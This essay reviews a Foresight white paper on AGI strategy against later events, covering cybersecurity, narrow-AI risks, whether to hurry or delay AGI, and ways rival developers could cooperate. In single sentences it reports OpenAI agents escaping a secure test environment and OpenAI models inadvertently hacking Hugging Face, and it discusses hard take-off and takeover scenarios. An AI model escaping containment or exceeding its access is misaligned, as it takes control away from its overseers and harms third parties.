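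The white paper also recommends learning from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly without a central owner. Bitcoin and Ethereum use them to record who owns their currencies. Duettmann writes that most companies can prosper with insecure systems because their surroundings are not "hostile enough". On a blockchain, thieves can exploit a flaw to steal money immediately and the victims cannot recover it, so insecure projects fail early and publicly. She hoped the surviving projects would spread until they replaced conventional systems.

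Her own example weakens this argument. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, and most of Ethereum's community then agreed to alter the ledger so that investors could recover their money. Early failure also removes only the flaws that attackers already know how to find. The systems that survive can all depend on the same mathematics and share a weakness that nobody has noticed. In December 2026 the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use, though it did not say that anyone had broken them.

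### Would it be safer to leave rivals vulnerable?

Some participants questioned whether better security was desirable. An organisation that is ahead in developing AGI might want to stop a rival from catching up. It could disable the rival's computers with a cyberattack if they were vulnerable, but if they were secure, it might use military force instead, which would probably kill more people. A successful cyberattack could also give the leader time to work on safety.

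Others replied that such an attack could destabilise everyone, even if it was less deadly than a bombing. Participants did not agree on which situation would be more stable. The objection is also weak because rivals often use the same software. A flaw that lets the leader into the runner-up's computers may also let the runner-up, or a criminal, into the leader's. Leaving the flaw unfixed would also expose hospitals and power grids for the sake of an attack that might never be necessary.

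### Five concerns about narrow AI

The white paper predicts that autonomous weapons will favour attackers, because cheap drones that recognise their targets would let a few people do more harm. These weapons could also upset the balance between military powers, and because it can be hard to tell who launched them, one state might attack while posing as another. In 2016 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to set up a formal group of experts on the subject. In May 2025 states were still holding informal consultations in New York, although the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The war in Ukraine has shown that Duettmann was right that these weapons would become cheaper and more widespread. It is too early to say whether autonomy favours attackers overall, since armies also use it to shoot drones down.

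Duettmann describes a feedback loop in **corporate power**, in which large companies collect more data about people, use it to target them with more persuasive messages, and grow larger still. She thought governments could become weaker by comparison, but also suggested that a very large company might be unable to refuse a government's orders because it can't simply close down. The Record reported that the US government forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline in June 2026 over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. This fits the second possibility better. AI companies may still be gaining power over their customers and competitors, but the evidence so far doesn't suggest that they have become more powerful than the US government.

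One concern is that **faster science** through AI could produce dangerous discoveries before anyone has studied their risks. Duettmann's example of AI-led research is a 2015 study of a long-standing problem, how flatworms regenerate. In under 42 hours, an algorithm found a model that fitted existing experiments, but biologists still had to test it.

The results of 2026 are far more impressive. In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, came in November.

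This strongly supports the prediction that AI would speed up discovery, and the cryptographic weaknesses are clear examples of discoveries with dangerous uses. The white paper's main concern was biotechnology and molecular machines, where it warned that the cost of harming many people could fall steadily. Results in mathematics are weak evidence about those fields, because a computer can check a proof immediately while a biologist has to wait for an experiment.

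According to the white paper, better face and voice recognition would help governments watch people, and convincing forgeries would make genuine recordings easier to doubt. Duettmann thought there might be too much false material for anyone to establish the truth fast enough to keep up with the news. The remedies she mentions include prediction markets, which reward people for being right.

She also wanted developers to work on AI that reveals the truth, such as software that points out bias or emotional influence in a text, though she warned that software trained on biased data could be biased itself. In December 2026 the public struggled to find out what was wrong with the internet's cryptography because those who knew the details stayed silent, not because of forgery. Convincing forgeries could make such confusion worse, but this case isn't evidence about that or about government surveillance.

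Finally, participants expected AI to redistribute wealth, status and power, and feared **unrest** among those who lost out. They mentioned a universal basic income, similar guarantees of goods or outcomes, and an "Inheritance Day" on which society would share out resources that nobody yet owns. The fear of unrest remains largely untested. AI can now do many office tasks, but Todd's October 2026 review of forecasts found no large effect on employment yet. If people have not lost their incomes on a large scale, the absence of unrest doesn't show that they would accept that calmly.

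## Whether to hurry or delay AGI, and how rivals could cooperate

A safety plan that suits many timelines doesn't settle whether anyone should try to speed up or delay AGI. Participants' recommendations ranged from building AGI as soon as possible to never building it. Duettmann sets out the arguments and calls for more work to compare them.

### Two arguments for hurrying

One argument for hurrying is that computers keep getting more powerful, so an AGI that arrives later will have more computing power. That makes a "hard take-off" more likely, in which an AI improves itself to superintelligence within weeks, days or even hours of the last human intervention. People would have little or no time to correct such a system, so it would be less likely to uphold human values. If this is right, an early AGI on weaker hardware would be safer.

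The argument assumes that hardware improves at the same rate whatever happens in AI. This is doubtful, because progress in AI gives companies a reason to buy more chips and design better ones, so hurrying AGI may hurry the hardware too. The argument also considers only the speed of take-off. An earlier AGI might give people more time to react once it arrived, but it would leave them less time for safety research beforehand.

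The other argument depends on the difference between state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, and transition risk, which people face once, when moving from one situation to another. Duettmann describes the present as a state risk, because anyone who can develop an AGI could deploy it and cause a catastrophe. A developer might end this period by quickly building a "minimum viable" AI, just powerful enough to prevent a takeover by a hostile group or another AI, and refining it later. Deploying it could itself cause a catastrophe, but if it went well, the state risk would end. Moving early would also mean acting while few organisations can compete.

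Suppose, as an invented example, that the state risk is 2% a year. The chance of a catastrophe within 20 years is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If deploying the minimal system today has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise ends the danger, deploying it is better than doing nothing. But if ten years of safety research would cut the transition risk to 5%, the world would have about an 82% chance of surviving the ten years and a 95% chance of surviving the deployment. The total risk would be about 22%, so delaying would be better than deploying today.

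| Strategy (invented numbers) | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never deploy the system | 33% |
| Deploy now, with a transition risk of 25% | 25% |
| Wait ten years, then deploy with a transition risk of 10% | 26% |
| Wait ten years, then deploy with a transition risk of 5% | 22% |

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. Waiting ten years lowers the total risk only if it cuts the transition risk below about 8%. If the state risk were 3% a year, the total would be about 30% even if waiting cut the transition risk to 5%, and hurrying would be safer. The choice therefore depends on how fast safety research reduces the transition risk and how fast the state risk accumulates, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

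The timing of a delay also matters. Duettmann reports that some researchers think much of the technical safety work must wait until AGI is close, because it depends on the kind of system developers build. If they are right, a short pause just before deployment could achieve far more than ten years of delay now. Others disagreed, but this possibility is one reason she thinks developers should work out now how they could slow down together later.

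The argument for a minimal system also assumes that rivals would let someone deploy it. A system that could stop everyone else from using AGI would be extremely powerful, and other states might attack its owner before it was deployed. Duettmann mentions nuclear war as a possible result. Any estimate of the transition risk would have to include the chance of such an attack.

### AI services instead of AGI

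Eric Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, recommended postponing AGI until researchers had solved the safety problem, and possibly forever. The white paper summarises a 2017 draft of the argument, and Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, later reduced it to a few steps:

- AI systems come from research and development, which consists of many separate tasks.
- Developers can automate these tasks one by one, so AI can speed up its own field without any system rewriting itself.
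- If this continues far enough, it leads to "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that can do any task people want, including the development of new services.
- Such a collection already provides general intelligence, so an autonomous AGI would add little.

AGI would then come late, if at all, into a world with other powerful AI systems that could help people manage it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gives translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. But he warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build.

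Duettmann replies that whoever is closest to AGI decides whether to build it. A leading developer who regards narrow AI as the "eternal second-best option" has a reason to build AGI, whatever the others do. Even if Drexler is right that AGI adds little, the plan would fail if developers didn't believe it.

Drexler's description of AI research has held up well, since companies are automating it task by task rather than through a seed AGI. The idea of holding back general systems has held up much less well. One model can now translate, write software and prove theorems, and companies let such models work as agents on long tasks. Companies do sell services, but they usually build them by adapting a general model, which is easier than building a separate narrow system for every job. Duettmann's reply was sound, because developers were never likely to give up that advantage voluntarily.

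The part of the proposal that remains useful is to limit even a general model's task and access. These limits can fail, as they did when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Foresight's 2019 report, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, includes a plan for AI services that turn into agents. The plan, "intelligent voluntary cooperation", would rely on many different human and artificial agents gaining more from trade than from force, and on secure computers to keep their dealings voluntary. It requires a lasting balance of power, which the 2017 participants had not agreed would be safe.

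### One leader or several competitors

A world is unipolar if one actor is far ahead in developing AGI, and multipolar if several compete. The main argument for a single leader is that it can slow down to work on safety without being overtaken, whereas close competitors are tempted to neglect safety because the first to reach AGI gains so much.

The 2018 report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues discusses a model of a race to AGI by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams take more risks if they believe that the losers will never catch up, even if they are wrong. Sharing information about progress can reduce the danger when one team is far ahead, because the leader learns that it has time to be careful. When the teams are level, the same information can lead each to skimp a little more on safety. The report adds that in practice sharing information may still help by building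 trust.

A leader would also have to stay ahead while others had strong reasons to threaten it. According to the 2018 report, merely suspecting that a developer is close to AGI could be reason enough, because the developer can't easily prove that its system is safe or will benefit everyone. Duettmann points out that if rivals can mount a serious threat, the world is better described as weakly multipolar.

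Supporters of a multipolar world pointed to totalitarian regimes and argued that checks and balances are safer than trusting a small elite. The white paper answers that an all-powerful ruler need not be oppressive and might do very little beyond forbidding violence. That is possible, but if the ruler later became oppressive, nobody could remove them.

The objection to having several competitors is that technology develops unevenly, so each may have brief periods when an attack would succeed. A competitor in such a period has a reason to strike first if it expects its rivals to have their own later. A multipolar world is therefore stable in the long run only if defence keeps the advantage or victims can always retaliate. Even then, the competitors may waste resources on an arms race.

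Participants did not agree on which world was safer. In a July 2026 statement, senior employees of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their statement is good evidence for the concern that racing discourages caution, but it doesn't show that a company without competitors would be careful.

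### Five routes to cooperation

Duettmann describes five ways to encourage cooperation and finds a weakness in each. The least demanding is to let developers trade data, which they might do as they need more of it, and which could get them used to working together. She doubts this would be enough, because the free internet might already contain all the data AGI requires. Developers later trained large language models mostly on public text, so they had little need for their rivals' data.

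Shared data may be more useful for particular problems. The 2019 report cites a study in which many advances came 18 years after the first paper on the method they used but only 3 years after a suitable dataset became available. The US Department of Defense, for instance, owned over a million pathology slides that could train medical AI if someone digitised them.

A stricter proposal was to **class AI as green, yellow or red** and ban the red class, which would include advanced hardware and systems that recursively improve themselves, so that everyone slowed down at a critical moment. But it is hard to tell which design features are most dangerous, and inspectors can monitor hardware fairly easily but would struggle to check software. The 2018 report compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require distinctive materials and sites large enough for satellites to see. Dangerous uses of AI are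 much harder to tell from harmless ones.

The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would regulate developers without banning any class of system. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Other recent rules are similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

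Two other proposals in Congress come closer to a red class, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Rules based on what a model can do don't require regulators to know which designs are dangerous, so they avoid part of the difficulty Duettmann identified. None of these proposals is law.

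Sam Altman of OpenAI and others had suggested a global council that represented everyone affected by AGI. Duettmann thought the council could learn from the UN, which brings many small discussions together in one open forum. But UN resolutions often lack force, because the organisation has no efficient way to make decisions and gives members too little reason to comply. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, but these too can only inform governments, not bind them.

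Britain hopes to get an agreement through the G20, a group of major economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for this "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
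- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The government is giving this agreement priority over a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The announcement mentions no penalty for breaking the compact, so the compact could have the same weakness as a UN resolution. Nobody yet knows how to keep the promise in its first principle, either. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Britain's AI Security Institute as finding "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

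Even a compact without penalties may be hard to agree on. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, cites Politico in reporting that Britain must reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. CSIS notes that international meetings on AI have also turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

The most unusual proposal was to punish defectors with **smart contracts**, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. A country could agree to have its national secrets released if it broke a treaty. This is meant to make cheating unprofitable, but it still depends on good monitoring. In an invented example, a country gains 10 by secretly racing ahead and loses 15 if the contract punishes it. The threat then works only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

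Hackers, abuse or a flaw in the code could also trigger the penalty when nobody had cheated. Duettmann compares this danger with the "doomsday device" that strategists discussed in the Cold War. The 2018 report adds that it may be impossible to write a contract that covers every case or to connect it to real-world events, and suggests that blockchains could instead keep a record that is hard to alter. The American bill and the British compact rely on people to check developers, which seems wiser while software can't reliably establish whether someone has broken an agreement.

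Finally, developers could present safety as a common good and AGI as a shared project, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Duettmann thought a "CERN for AI" could help but would not overcome the incentive to cheat and move first. She also mentioned the unilateralist's curse: when any member of a group can act alone, the most reckless or mistaken member decides for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would deploy it.

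Participants in the 2019 meeting discussed more concrete versions of this idea. One was a government-funded centre for AI in health, similar to CERN. Another was a "windfall clause", under which companies would commit in advance to share any profits above a very high level. If the winner had to share its gains, the others would lose less by coming second. But the clause would cover only profits, so it would do little to stop a race for military power.

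### The antitrust obstacle

In September 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies came close to treating safety as a shared project. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in federal court in California. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept companies asking the government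 for regulation.

The white paper proposes that competitors coordinate but does not discuss antitrust law. The 2018 report even recommends that companies signal cooperation through public statements, and the plaintiffs now cite such statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. Publicly supporting a rival's proposal is not obviously a binding deal, so the claim may fail, but the threat of similar lawsuits could still make companies cautious.

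Companies can sometimes act alone. Fortune also reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment. But a pause to fix one company's problem is easier than a long slowdown that lets competitors catch up. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may not agree to slow down together, so each would have to do so separately, which competition discourages. A government could resolve this by setting the same rules for everyone or by permitting safety talks. Amodei's essay had asked the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

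### Advice to governments and the later meetings

Besides its specific proposals, the white paper recommends more generally that governments investigate near-term threats, especially in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and unemployment caused by automation. It also recommends that they encourage a cooperative and open culture within and between countries, and give AI safety organisations more money and support.

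The last recommendation would have benefited many participants' employers, but that doesn't make it wrong. The British government has since funded related work. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

The cultural recommendation was the vaguest, and participants in the later meetings did the most to develop it. The 2018 participants advised rivals to begin with specific, low-stakes issues. For example, China was then expected to have about five years' more experience than the United States with zones for fully autonomous cars, so the two countries could discuss a practical problem both had to solve. Such work would set precedents and build personal contacts for harder negotiations. The participants also recommended shared benchmarks, so negotiators could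 at least agree on how to measure progress.

Success on small issues may not carry over to AGI. The 2018 report acknowledges that people usually follow social norms when little is at stake, but that nobody knows how they will behave when the stakes are high and they cannot learn from mistakes. Low-stakes cooperation is still worth trying, because it requires little and negotiators who already know each other can act faster in a crisis.

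In 2019 Brian Tse, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that Chinese and foreign developers work together to reduce accidents, misuse and racing, and commit to sharing AI's benefits broadly. They could do so through partnerships between laboratories, industry and academic groups, and networks of experts, which might survive disputes between governments. But even a well-meant technical exchange could help a rival's military.

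The same concern applies to publishing research. The 2019 participants suggested that developers could delay publication, leave out dangerous details or share the work only with certain groups. Anthropic and OpenAI made such a choice in December 2026 about weaknesses they had found in cryptography.
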